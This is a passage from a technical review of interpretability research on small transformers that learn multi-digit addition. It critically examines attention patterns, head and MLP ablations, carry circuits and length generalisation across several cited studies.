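Some accurate adders show no staircase at all. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer. One was a standard transformer. The other had a gate on every connection between two positions, which opened with a probability that depended on the query and key:

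$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero, whereas ordinary attention always leaves a small positive weight. Training penalised the expected number of open gates, which pushed the network towards using as few connections as possible.

The standard and sparse networks both gave the right sums in the published examples, which include questions with no carry, one carry and two carries. The standard network spread information about each token over all the positions, and its attention plots show no recognisable method. In the sparse network's first layer, each answer digit attended to the digits of the same place value in the two numbers. In the second layer, it attended to the carry, but only in questions that had one.

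The second-layer connections turn on or off depending on the digits, unlike a staircase pattern, which depends on position and looks much the same for every question. The query and key determine whether a connection is on, so they must already contain information about whether there is a carry. The plot therefore shows the result of a computation done at least partly elsewhere in the network.

### Reading an algorithm from an attention plot

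The sparse network's plots may not show what the standard network does, because Draye and colleagues trained the two separately, and networks with different constraints may well learn different methods. They found evidence of such a difference in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after further training had made its attention sparse. On two language tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. For individual connections between tokens, measured on ordinary text, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that the extra training reorganises the computation as well as removing unimportant connections, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. For the two-digit adders, they present only attention plots and no ablations to test what the connections do.

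A clear staircase can also give a false impression of how, or how well, a network adds. Kruthoff's one-layer networks have staircases, but his PCA plots never show them grouping questions by whether a column receives a carry, and he concludes that they don't implement the carrying algorithm. He also trained a two-layer network on three-digit sums and tested it on six-digit ones. Halfway through training, its staircases lined up the right digits across all six columns, yet it answered only about 20% of the six-digit questions correctly.

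A staircase is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correct addition. Attention patterns still help narrow the search for the parts of a circuit, because a head that gives no weight to a column's digits can't be reading them directly from their tokens. Quirke and colleagues use attention this way in their automated search. A node is a candidate for a subtask only if it attends to the relevant digits, occupies a valid position and produces the expected kind of output, such as three separate clusters for the three carry statuses. The researchers then ablate the node to see whether the predicted errors appear.

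## How a one-layer model computes each answer digit

In Quirke and Barez's one-layer network, three heads give each step access to three neighbouring columns. Quirke and Barez used this attention pattern, ablations and loss curves to infer a circuit for the middle digits of the answer. The circuit explains why the network can carry into the next column but fails on longer cascades. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the circuit than for others.

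### The circuit for A3

In 54321+77779=132100, the answer digit $A_3$ is 2. The column 3 digits, 4 and 7, have a base add (SA) of 1, and the carry from column 2 (3+7) raises it to 2. According to Quirke and Barez, the network finds this digit in a single step. The trailing head supplies $SA_3$, the middle head supplies make carry and sum-is-nine for column 2, and the leading head supplies make carry for column 1. The MLP then combines the three heads' outputs into the answer digit.

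$SA_3$ has ten possible values. Column 2 has three relevant states, and column 1 has two because it either makes a carry or doesn't. That gives $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ combinations. The states of columns 2 and 1 matter only because they determine what to add to $SA_3$:

| Column 2 | Column 1 makes a carry | Column 1 makes no carry |
|---|---|---|
| Sums to 10 or more | add 1 | add 1 |
| Sums to 9 | add 1 | add 0 |
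| Sums to 8 or less | add 0 | add 0 |

Half of these six cases add 1, so each digit from 0 to 9 is the right output for six of the 60 combinations. For example, $A_3$ is 2 if $SA_3$ is 2 and the case adds 0, or if $SA_3$ is 1 and the case adds 1.

$A_2$ works the same way, and Quirke and Barez count 12 such middle digits in 15-digit addition. The last two digits need less: $A_1$ depends on $SA_1$ and the carry from the units, and $A_0$ is just $SA_0$. In compact form, the pseudocode is:

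```
for n = 4, 3, 2, 1, 0:
    carry = 0
    if D[n-1] + D'[n-1] >= 10:
        carry = 1
    if D[n-1] + D'[n-1] == 9 and D[n-2] + D'[n-2] >= 10:
        carry = 1
    A[n] = (D[n] + D'[n] + carry) mod 10
```

Columns to the right of the units count as zero. The loop keeps nothing from one digit to the next, so it can start at the highest digit.

For 54321+77779, the column sums from left to right are 12, 11, 10, 9 and 10. $A_4$ is the last digit of 12+1, which is 3, and $A_3$ is the last digit of 11+1, which is 2. Column 1 sums to 9 and the units make a carry, so the second condition applies and $A_2$ is the last digit of 10+1, which is 1. $A_1$ is the last digit of 9+1, and $A_0$ is the last digit of 10, so both are 0. The loop produces 32100, which is correct apart from the leading 1 that it doesn't calculate.

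For 445+555=1000, the same rule fails at $A_3$:

| Digit | Own column's sum | Next column's sum | Sum of the column after that | Carry added | Output | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_3$ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| $A_2$ | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_1$ | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_0$ | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 00000 because the carry comes from the units column, while the calculation of $A_3$ uses only columns 3, 2 and 1. Quirke and Barez confirmed that the trained network has low loss on questions like 45+55=100 and high loss on questions like 445+555=1000.

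### When the calculation happens

To find out when the network does this work, Quirke and Barez removed the contents of the residual stream at one token position at a time. They describe replacing the contents with an average in the main text, but setting them to zero in the appendix. In a second version of the test, they used over 100 hand-written and 64 random questions, and sorted the wrong answers by which digits were wrong.

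| Position | Token there | Average loss after ablation | Most common error | Questions with that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | question, up to $D'_0$ | 0.070 | | |
| 11 | equals sign | 0.322 | $A_5$ only | 47 |
| 12 | $A_5$ | 0.497 | $A_4$ only | 97 |
| 13 | $A_4$ | 0.604 | $A_3$ only | 85 |
| 14 | $A_3$ | 0.921 | $A_2$ only | 72 |
| 15 | $A_2$ | 1.181 | $A_1$ only | 74 |
| 16 | $A_1$ | 1.021 | $A_0$ only | 82 |
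| 17 | $A_0$ | 0.070 | | |

So each position from 11 to 16 is used mainly for one answer digit, and the network computes each digit one step before it appears in the sequence. At each of these positions, the most common error was more than six times as frequent as the second most common.

The architecture makes these results almost inevitable, so they are less informative than they look. In a one-layer network, the heads can read only the embeddings of other positions, because no earlier layer has added anything to them. Whatever the network computes at position 8 therefore affects only its output at that position, which isn't part of the answer. The output at position 17 isn't an answer digit either. The matching losses of 0.070 are probably the network's normal loss on the test questions.

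Quirke and Barez find it notable that the network doesn't work out carries before it has received the whole second number, although they think it could. They suggest that a compact method may be easier to learn. But computing carries early wouldn't help a one-layer network, because a carry computed at position 8 couldn't reach position 13. The only new information that passes from one step to the next is the digit the network has just written.

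The same reasoning explains some of the less common errors. In a few questions, $A_5$ was wrong when Quirke and Barez ablated position 12, although the network had already produced $A_5$ at position 11. The network must therefore get those questions wrong even without ablation, which is plausible because the hand-written questions include long cascades such as 81818+18182.

### What the head ablations show

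Ablating single heads is more informative, because the architecture doesn't determine what each head does. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss on questions without carries. The loss rose only from 0.05 to 0.08 when they ablated the leading or middle head, but it rose to 3.7 when they ablated the trailing head, which they call the third.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, and 3.7 to about 2.5%. Guessing evenly among ten digits would give a loss of 2.3, so the network's loss of 3.7 without its trailing head is worse than chance. This is good evidence that the trailing head supplies the information needed for the digit sum.

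The appendix gives different labels and figures for what appears to be the same test. Ablating "Head 1" raises the loss to 4.7, while ablating Heads 0 and 2 gives losses of 0.016 and 0.062, respectively. Head 1 may well be the "third" head, since the main text numbers the heads by the order in which they reach a digit pair. But the figures can't come from the same measurement, because 0.016 is lower than the 0.05 that the main text gives for the intact network. Both sets of results are still evidence that a single head handles base add.

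The evidence about the other two heads is weaker. On questions of all kinds, ablating the middle head did less damage than ablating the trailing head, and ablating the leading head did little. The circuit would produce this order. In random questions, the column that the middle head attends to makes a carry 45% of the time. The leading head's column decides the answer digit only if it makes a carry and the middle head's column sums to 9, which happens 4.5% of the time. But a ranking by importance doesn't show what the heads compute. Quirke and Barez report no patching experiment that changes only whether column 1 makes a carry, for example, and checks whether $A_3$ changes as predicted.

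The loss curves give some further evidence that the network learns digit sums and carries separately. Quirke and Barez sorted the training questions by whether a given digit needed only base add, a carry from the next column, or a carry through a column that sums to 9. For digit 3, the first two groups began with the same high loss. Both losses then fell quickly, base add faster, before improving slowly. This fits separate learning, since knowing about a carry is of little use without the digit sum. The curve for the third group was much noisier, which Quirke and Barez attribute to the long cascades.

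### The unproven lookup

Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the correct digit for each of the 60 combinations, but say they haven't proved this experimentally. They argue that the MLP is large enough to store 60 entries without interference, which shows that a lookup is possible but not that the network uses one. They leave a detailed ablation study of the MLP to future work.

There is also a problem with the idea that the heads hand over three finished results. With attention fixed by position, a head can only add a contribution from one digit to a contribution from the other. Suppose that such a sum, $f(a) + g(b)$, equals 1 when $a + b \ge 10$ and 0 otherwise. The pairs 0+0, 9+0 and 0+9 must all give 0:

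$$f(0)+g(0) = f(9)+g(0) = f(0)+g(9) = 0.$$

It follows that $f(9) + g(9) = 0$ as well, but this sum should be 1 because 9+9 makes a carry. A head can therefore supply the information needed to work out make carry, but it can't compute it. The same is true of base add and sum-is-nine, which also aren't sums of two separate contributions.

The MLP must therefore reduce many different inputs to 60 cases or fewer. If each head gives equal weight to its two digits, there can be up to 55 different inputs for each column and $55^3 = 166{,}375$ for three columns. The MLP might group these inputs into cases and look up each answer in a table, or it might compare column sums with thresholds and then add the carry. Both methods would give the same answers, and head ablations can't distinguish them.

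### The first two digits and the pattern of losses

Quirke and Barez say that the circuit for $A_3$ could also produce $A_4$, but they suspect that the network computes $A_5$ and $A_4$ by a better method, which they did not work out. The loss on digit 4 starts and stays lower than the loss on digits 1 to 3. This difference persisted with other random seeds and in networks for 10-digit and 15-digit numbers.

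The paper offers two partial explanations, but neither is convincing for $A_4$. The first, that digit 4 involves no long cascades, is contradicted by 04450+05550=010000, which has one and whose $A_4$ the pseudocode gets wrong. The second is that all three heads are active at the equals sign, which gives the network more computing power there than the $A_3$ circuit needs. This could help with $A_5$, which has no digit pair of its own and so leaves the trailing head free to attend to another column. It could help with $A_4$ only through the written digit $A_5$, because the next position can't read anything else that the network computed at the equals sign. $A_5$ is useful when column 4 sums to 9, which happens in only one question in ten: $A_4$ must then be 0 if $A_5$ is 1, and 9 if $A_5$ is 0.

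The losses that Quirke and Barez report after training raise another difficulty:

| Digit | Final training loss | Can the pseudocode get it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | below 0.001 | not calculated |
| $A_4$ | below 0.001 | yes |
| $A_3$ | 0.003 | yes |
| $A_2$ | 0.008 | no |
| $A_1$ | 0.046 | no |
| $A_0$ | 0.001 | no |

More than three quarters of the loss comes from $A_1$, which needs only two columns and is always correct in the pseudocode. The losses are surprisingly low for the digits that the pseudocode sometimes gets wrong. Columns 2 and 1 both sum to 9 in 1% of random questions, and then $A_3$ depends on whether the units produce a carry. A network without access to the units could do little better than choose at random between two digits, giving a loss of about 0.69 on those questions. That alone would bring the average loss on $A_3$ to about 0.007, more than twice the reported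 figure. The loss on $A_4$ should be similar.

One possible reason is that the network gets some information from outside the three columns. Another is that the figures come from too few questions. Each training batch had 64 questions, and a random batch of that size has about an even chance of containing none in which columns 2 and 1 both sum to 9. But Quirke and Barez had made long cascades more common in training, which should have raised the losses rather than lowered them. Their claim that the algorithm explains all the observed behaviour is too strong, at least until someone accounts for the loss on $A_1$.

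### How often the rule should fail

The two-column rule fails on 1.35% of random five-digit questions, or 0.45% for each of the three columns where a missed carry can start, though Quirke and Barez don't predict an error rate. A missed carry that starts in column 0 makes $A_3$ wrong, and one that starts in column 1 makes $A_4$ wrong. A carry that starts in column 2 should change $A_5$, which the printed loop doesn't calculate, so the predicted error rate depends on how the network handles that digit.

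| Assumption | Predicted failures on random questions |
|---|---|
| $A_5$ follows the same two-column rule | 1.35% |
| $A_5$ is always right | 0.90% |
| $A_5$ and $A_4$ are always right | 0.45% |

The later one-layer reproduction failed 12,621 times in a million (1.26%). This is much closer to the first prediction than to the other two, so the model probably didn't have a much better method for $A_5$ or $A_4$. It must also have handled more than carries from the next column, or it would have failed far more often.

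The comparison assumes that the test questions were uniformly random. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, another version of their addition and subtraction paper, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) don't specify how they drew the questions. Testing on their training data would have given a much higher failure rate, because they altered questions in 60% of it to make more columns sum to 9. If each column in those questions had an even chance of being altered, the two-column rule would fail on about 20% of them and on 13% of all the training data. The failure rate of 1.26% therefore suggests that the test questions were uniformly random, but doesn't prove it.

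Even then, the match isn't exact. The rule predicts 13,500 failures in a million, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 230 either way. The network made 879 fewer errors, so it must have correctly answered some questions that the rule gets wrong, perhaps because its heads give a little weight to other columns. A count of errors by digit would be a better test, since the rule predicts equal numbers of questions in which the missed carry starts in columns 0, 1 and 2.

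Longer numbers would provide another test. The same rule should fail on about 3.6% of random 10-digit questions and 5.7% of 15-digit questions, because a cascade can start in more places.

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to lower the loss without adding a layer. More training examples with long cascades made the network learn faster but no better, so a shortage of examples wasn't the obstacle. Using four or five heads instead of three didn't help, and neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network extra steps between the end of the question and the first answer digit. Extra steps shouldn't help a one-layer network, because later positions can't use what earlier ones compute. These results suggest that this design doesn't easily learn to handle long cascades, though they don't prove that no one-layer network can.

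### A second network with the same pattern

Quirke and Barez also looked for the circuit in their second one-layer network, the one with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format.

The new network used only positions 12 to 17, from the answer's plus sign to $A_1$. In the new format, these are again the positions where it produces the six answer digits. Ablating any one of them caused between 467 and 804 failures in the test, with the fewest at the position that produces $A_5$. An automated search that combined attention patterns with ablations found nodes for base add, make carry and the use of sum-is-nine, but could not identify the purpose of some other nodes. The network handled a carry through one column that sums to 9 but failed on longer cascades.

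Quirke and Barez conclude that the two networks use essentially the same algorithm. The networks' shared strengths and weaknesses support this, as does the fact that the number of important heads falls towards the units digit in both. The matching positions aren't evidence for it, because the architecture would produce them with almost any algorithm. Two networks of nearly the same design are also too little evidence to judge how general the method is.

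### Kruthoff's one-layer networks

Kruthoff's one-layer networks apparently did not learn this circuit. In Kruthoff's PCA plots of 20,000 questions, made after the attention block and after the MLP, the points group by whether the column's own digits sum to 10 or more, but never by whether the column receives a carry.

For example, 123+134=257 has no carries, whereas in 126+137=263 the units carry into the tens. The tens digits are 2 and 3 in both questions, and Kruthoff's plots group the two kinds of question together at the tens position. But the network has to distinguish them there, because the tens digit of the answer is 5 in one and 6 in the other. The most visible distinction at this position is whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more, which affects the hundreds digit of the answer but not the tens digit.

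This is not conclusive, because Kruthoff plotted only the two directions of greatest variation, which can miss information about carries. He also noticed spiral shapes in the one-layer plots, which suggest that a nonlinear method might reveal more. A network with Quirke and Barez's circuit also might not form separate "carry" and "no carry" groups after the MLP, because it could compute the answer digit directly from information about three columns. But after the attention block, the tens position should contain information about the units column, and Kruthoff's plots show no sign of it.

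The accuracy of Kruthoff's networks is stronger evidence. His sums have three digits per number and totals below 1,000, so a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to 9. Quirke and Barez's two-column rule would therefore answer all of these sums correctly. Kruthoff's one-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy, so they can't have learned the complete rule.

Several design differences could explain this. Kruthoff's networks have two heads, but the hundreds digit depends on all three columns, so at least one head would have to combine information about two of them. That needn't prevent a network from learning to add, since Quirke and Barez's two-head network did. The MLP may matter more, since Kruthoff's has 128 hidden units with which to sort many combinations of digits into a few cases and add the carry in a single step.

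The training also differed. Kruthoff used a fixed set of about 150,000 sums, with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Quirke and Barez used fresh questions throughout and added extra cascades. A lack of examples is unlikely to explain Kruthoff's result, because about 4% of his training sums, or some 6,000, have a carry that passes from the units through the tens. When he removed the weight penalty, some runs reached reasonable accuracy, but results varied widely, and the loss on new questions eventually rose in some runs.

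The difference between encoder-only and decoder-only networks probably matters less than the number of heads and the width of the MLP, neither of which Kruthoff varied in his one-layer experiments. In a one-layer network of either kind, the answer positions can attend to the whole question but can't use the results of computations at other positions. A decoder can also attend to the answer digits it has already written, but the two-column rule doesn't use them. Training one-layer networks with three heads, a wider MLP, or both on Kruthoff's sums would show whether either change is enough for the circuit to appear.

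## How two-layer models divide the work between attention and MLPs

A second layer lets a network fetch and combine results that the first layer has already computed. In three-digit addition, Kruthoff's two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy on the sums that his one-layer networks never fully learned. The two-layer networks largely divide the work between components: the first layer adds the digits in each column, the second layer's attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the carry.

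### Five kinds of sums

Kruthoff's two-layer networks have the same design as his one-layer networks, apart from the extra layer. They are encoder-only, with two heads per layer, vectors of length 128 and 128 hidden units in each MLP. He trained six networks from different random starting weights, for 1,000 passes through 30% of the 500,500 sums. Each network outputs the hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer at once, at token positions 7, 8 and 9 respectively.

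Kruthoff sorted the sums by where carries occur to see which parts of the model matter for carrying. All totals are below 1,000, so the hundreds column never produces a carry, which leaves five cases.

| Columns that reach 10 on their own | Kruthoff's label | Example | Carry into tens | Carry into hundreds | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | NC | 123+134=257 | no | no | 33.2% |
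| Tens only | C@1 | 152+163=315 | no | yes | 22.3% |
| Units only, tens sum to 8 or less | C@2 | 126+137=263 | yes | no | 22.3% |
| Tens and units | C all | 157+268=425 | yes | yes | 18.2% |
| Units only, tens sum to 9 | C all con. | 157+248=405 | yes | yes | 4.0% |

Only the last class contains a cascade, and the carry in it passes through a single column.

### Where each step happens

Kruthoff breaks carrying into four steps: add the digits in each column, check whether each sum reaches 10, find the columns that receive a carry, and add the carry. He located the steps partly with PCA plots of 20,000 sums, made after the attention and after the MLP in each layer.

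In the first layer, the staircase attention and the skip connection bring together the two digits of each column. The main direction in the plots then already separates columns that reach 10 from those that don't. The first MLP tightens these groups, and in the tens and units a second direction separates sums of exactly 9. These groups match the three carry statuses 1, 0 and U. Kruthoff instead explains the separation of 9 by the fact that no pair of digits with a sum of 10 or more can have 9 as the last digit of its sum. His explanation also fits the units column, where a sum of 9 doesn't affect carrying. But the MLP applies the same function at every position, so a distinction that only the tens need could easily appear in the units too.

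The second layer's attention moves this information to the equals signs. In the run that Kruthoff plots in detail, one head moves information to each column from the columns to its right, while the other head and the skip connection supply the column's own sum. The attention depends on the class of sum. For example, when only the tens reach 10, the hundreds position attends to the two tens digits. The head can distinguish these classes because the first layer has already written information about the column sums into the vectors the second layer reads.

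After this attention layer, the main direction separates columns that receive a carry from columns that don't. At the hundreds position, 157+248 falls on the same side as 157+268 even though its tens digits sum to only 9, so the network has already computed that the carry from the units passes through the tens. After the last MLP, sums are grouped by answer digit instead of by carry. For example, the tens digits in 126+137 sum to 5, but the carry makes the answer digit 6, and the sum lies near others with a 6 in the tens place.

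The other five networks showed the same two stages, but the main evidence for this division of work comes from Kruthoff's ablation experiments.

### Removing the decision head

Kruthoff set the output of each of the two second-layer heads to zero in turn. One always mattered more, and he calls it the decision head because it helps determine whether a column gets a carry. The table gives average accuracy over the six networks after he removed either this head or the whole last MLP. The second number in each pair is the share of answers that were wrong by exactly one.

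| Class | Answer digit | Carry due? | Without decision head | Without last MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | hundreds | no | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| NC | tens | no | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| C@1 | hundreds | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.86 |
| C@1 | tens | no | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| C@2 | hundreds | no | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.11 |
| C@2 | tens | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
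| C all | hundreds | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.86 |
| C all | tens | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
| C all con. | hundreds | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.88 |
| C all con. | tens | yes | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

When the decision head's output is replaced with zero, every digit that should receive a carry still gets it, and the units digit, which never receives one, is always right. The errors are all unneeded carries. So the head can't be the only source of the signal to carry, and it may normally stop the last MLP from adding a carry where none is due. Using zero as the replacement could also explain this pattern, if the MLP happens to respond to a vector without the head's output as it would to one that signals a carry. Replacing the output with its average would help to separate the two explanations.

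Some of the damaged networks must have added a carry to most of the columns that didn't need one, while others rarely did. Kruthoff describes the networks as unsure about these columns, where their average accuracies are near one half, but he also reports a standard deviation of about 0.38 between runs. If each network had been right about half the time, the standard deviation would have been close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.38 around 0.5, a typical network's accuracy was closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

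When Kruthoff removed the decision head, the PCA plots no longer separated carry columns from no-carry columns. At the tens position, for example, 152+163 became mixed up with sums like 157+268, which need a carry from the ones column. Removing the other head changed the details of the plot but left the separation intact.

The evidence does not fully support this head's name. Kruthoff notes that the route through the head is typically not the only one. Quirke and colleagues found that several heads in their own networks deliver the same carry, and they could not show that any single head selects the column that determines that carry.

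### Removing the last MLP

Removing the last MLP has the opposite effect. Digits that need no carry mostly stay right, but the carries disappear. For a carry that starts in the tens, accuracy on the hundreds digit falls to 0.14, and adding one to the network's output corrects the remaining 0.86 of cases. This suggests that the final vector gives the digit sum even without the MLP's contribution, and that the MLP changes it to the next digit where a carry is due. The evidence is strong, because a part that did something else would be unlikely to produce errors of exactly one in exactly these columns.

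Kruthoff doesn't report how much the results of this test varied between runs. The average of 0.14 could come from six networks with similar results, or from one network in which most carries into the hundreds survived and five in which none did.

The last MLP also does more than add carries. For sums with the same result, Kruthoff measured the range of similarities between their vectors before and after the MLP. The range shrank to 42% of its earlier size at the hundreds position, 13% at the tens and 28% at the units. Nothing carries into the units, so the MLP must be doing something else there, perhaps removing leftover differences between pairs such as 2+1 and 3+0.

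### The carry neurons

Kruthoff then looked for the hidden neurons in the last MLP that add the carry. He selected those that were more active on a class of sums with carries than on sums without any, which were about 86 of the 128 neurons in one network. Setting them to zero left every sum without carries correct and made every sum with a carry wrong. Adding the missing carried 1s to the answers corrected all of these errors.

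This effect is cleaner than the average effect of removing the whole MLP. But the 86 neurons make up two thirds of the layer, so they are not a small specialised group, and Kruthoff doesn't compare them with a random set of the same size. He also found a similar split by decomposing the MLP's input weights into their main directions, without using the activations. Neurons at one end of the leading direction were active when a column needed a carry, and neurons at the other end were active when it didn't.

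The specialisation begins early in training. Kruthoff removed the last MLP after every epoch and compared the network's errors with those of a network that adds perfectly but never carries. The correlation between the two sets of errors began to rise at a visible kink in the test loss and reached 0.98 by the end of training.

### A more direct test of the carry

None of these ablations swaps one carry value for another while leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) did this for multiplication in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained six-layer decoder-only networks to multiply four-digit numbers, where carries can be as large as 30. The sequence of representations resembles Kruthoff's. After the fourth layer, the vectors that predict the thousands digit lie on a ring in order of the incoming carry, and after the last layer they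 group by answer digit.

Satariyan and colleagues then paired questions in which the products for a column had the same (or nearly the same) sum but the incoming carries differed. At the token that predicts that column's digit, they copied a single vector from one question to the other. When they did this after the fifth layer for the thousands digit, the model predicted the digit implied by the other question's carry in 84% of cases. For the ten-thousands digit, it did so in only 15% of cases, because much of the information was still at a neighbouring position. The test can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored column total that includes the carry.

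The same test would show little in Kruthoff's networks. Nothing after the second layer's attention moves information between positions, so copying the whole tens vector from 126+137 into 123+134 would change the answer's tens digit from 5 to 6 regardless of the mechanism. An informative test would copy only the decision head's output.

### Digits on a pentagon

Kruthoff sometimes found the digits arranged in a ring. In one network, the tens position after the second layer's attention forms a pentagon whose corners hold the pairs 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. This is what happens if digit $n$ lies at

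$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{5}\right),$$

since $n$ and $n+5$ then share a point. Sums with a carry form a second pentagon, turned by one corner relative to the first. A third direction separates carry from no carry, and digits below 5 from the rest. A ring suits this task because the step from 9 to 0, which a carry into a 9 requires, is no longer than any other step.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar arrangement in a two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers. In its final layer, the digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, and matching corners again differ by 5. The third direction here separates odd from even, which is another way to tell $n$ from $n+5$. Kruthoff also saw a rough pentagon in a decoder-only network, but he didn't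 test whether any of his networks use the arrangement to add the carry.

### Where the division of work changes

Kruthoff concludes that networks with other sizes and training settings implement the same algorithm. The first two steps recur reliably, but the location of the last two varies, and the last MLP often performs other computations too.

With no penalty on large weights, removing the whole last MLP specifically impaired carrying in only one of six runs. With 1,024 hidden units instead of 128, removing it damaged all kinds of sums in most runs. In these cases Kruthoff had to select carry neurons to separate carrying from the rest, and he always selected a large share of the layer.

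| Network | Carry neurons | Share of the last MLP | Accuracy on digits that need a carry, without these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | about 86 of 128 | 67% | 0 |
| Trained on 10% of the sums | about 64 of 128 | 50% | 0.57 |
| Wider MLP, stronger weight penalty | about 282 of 512 | 55% | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Still wider MLP | about 650 of 1,024 | 63% | not reported |
| Decoder-only | about 92 of 128 | 72% | 0 to 0.27 |
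| Four-digit sums | about 94 of 128 | 73% | not reported |

The second row is the weakest result, since more than half of the carries survived. One of the networks trained on 10% of the sums also departed from the pattern, because its first-layer attention had already brought in information from the neighbouring column and its second-layer attention did not sort the sums by whether they needed a carry. Its last MLP still added the carry.

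Three-layer networks have no clear decision head. Removing any single head from the last two layers had little effect. In some runs, the familiar pattern of unneeded carries appeared only when Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention together with one of the two heads in the third, so several heads seem to share the carry decision. The last MLP still adds most carries, except when the tens digits sum to 9 and a carry arrives. In that case the tens digit is right 99% of the time even without the last MLP, so some earlier part of the network must already turn the 9 into a 0.

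The decoder-only networks are closer to the main design. Removing their decision head again causes unneeded carries, and removing the other second-layer head cuts accuracy on sums with carries to 0.34. But without the last MLP, 25–30% of carries into the hundreds remain correct, about twice the share in the encoder-only networks, so more of the carrying probably happens outside it. The PCA plots also separate the carries less clearly.

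### From three digits to six

Kruthoff's networks mostly failed to add numbers longer than those they were trained on, which a person who has learned to carry can do. He trained them on three-digit sums, with leading zeros to leave room for longer numbers, and they answered only 10–15% of six-digit sums correctly. In the network whose staircases had lined up all six columns, accuracy fell from about 20% at epoch 500 to 2% by the end of training, while its attention to the three higher columns deteriorated.

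A few longer sums in the training data can greatly improve a network's accuracy on sums of that length. Kruthoff used priming, which adds a small number of long examples to the training set from the start. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for multiplication. With 100 six-digit sums among 150,150 three-digit ones, a network answered 93% of six-digit sums correctly. In a separate experiment, Kruthoff took the unprimed network from epoch 500 and trained it for another 50 epochs on 500 six-digit sums, which raised its six-digit accuracy to 94%.

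Kruthoff suspects that both methods build on parts that three-digit training has already produced. The small number of examples supports this, because 100 sums are very few for learning six-digit addition from scratch. He cites the fact that the further training changed the overall size of the weights by only 0.2%, but this is weaker evidence, because weights can change a great deal without changing their overall size.

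The primed network has six-column staircases, and its layers separate column sums and carries in the expected order, but its last MLP works differently. Removing it lowered accuracy on nearly everything except sums with carries in the three highest columns, so Kruthoff infers that it corrects digits that receive no carry. A first-layer head seems to matter for carrying in those three columns. The claim that this network implements the same algorithm therefore holds for the steps but not for the components that perform them.

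Kruthoff acknowledges in a footnote that "algorithm" is not strictly the right word for a method that fails on longer numbers without extra training. Cho and colleagues likewise contrast transformers, which typically learn addition only up to the lengths they were trained on, with the general procedure that people follow. A fairer comparison is a hardware adder, which carries correctly but only across a fixed number of columns. Similarly, Kruthoff compares the last MLP to the second gate of a full adder, the one that combines a column's sum with the incoming carry, and removing the MLP to replacing that gate with a plain wire.

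Not all two-layer transformers fail on longer numbers, either. Jelassi and colleagues trained encoder-only networks on numbers of up to five digits. Those that encoded the distance between tokens, rather than each token's absolute position, reached up to 99.9% accuracy on ten-digit sums without priming, and networks with only two layers could also extend to ten digits. Kruthoff's position encoding also depends on distance, so the choice of encoding can't fully explain why his model fails. Size may matter, since the standard transformers that Jelassi and colleagues tested needed vectors of length 512 or more to extend at all, and Kruthoff's have length 128.

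### Only short cascades

The two-column rule answers every three-digit sum correctly, so perfect accuracy on these sums can't show whether a network could follow a carry any further. The primed network's 93% accuracy on six-digit sums is too high for a method that carries only into the next column, but lower than that of a method that can also pass a carry through one column whose digits sum to 9. The network therefore probably handles some cascades through one column, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it handles longer ones.

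Kruthoff's four-digit experiment has about 50 million possible sums, far too many for this small network to memorise. In 0.4% of them, a carry from the units passes through both the tens and the hundreds. The network reached perfect accuracy, so it must use more than a two-column rule. The experiment also gave the cleanest ablation result. Without the last MLP, the network got every digit that needed a carry wrong, and adding 1 to each of those digits made them all correct. However, this was a single run, and a rule that checked three lower columns would still have been enough for perfect accuracy.

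Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, found an extreme case in which high accuracy on random sums hid failures on long cascades. They trained two-layer networks on 32-digit sums to fill in the hidden digits of the answer one at a time. One version, trained with extra weight on digits it already predicted well, solved 99.9% of random sums but only 2.6% of sums in which at least 28 consecutive columns each added up to 9.

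## How two-layer models resolve long carry cascades

The sums that Kruthoff's networks answered perfectly had at most four digits, so no carry had to pass through more than two columns. Quirke and colleagues trained two-layer, decoder-only networks on longer numbers. Their five-digit network can pass a carry from the units to the first digit of the answer, and it made no errors on a million questions. If those questions were random, about 45 of them had a carry that started in the units and passed through all four other columns, enough to reveal a network that failed only on the longest cascades.

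### What the second layer adds

Two-layer models use the positions of the second number's digits to prepare information about carries, which the second layer then fetches. A one-layer network can do no useful work at these positions because it has no later layer to fetch the results.

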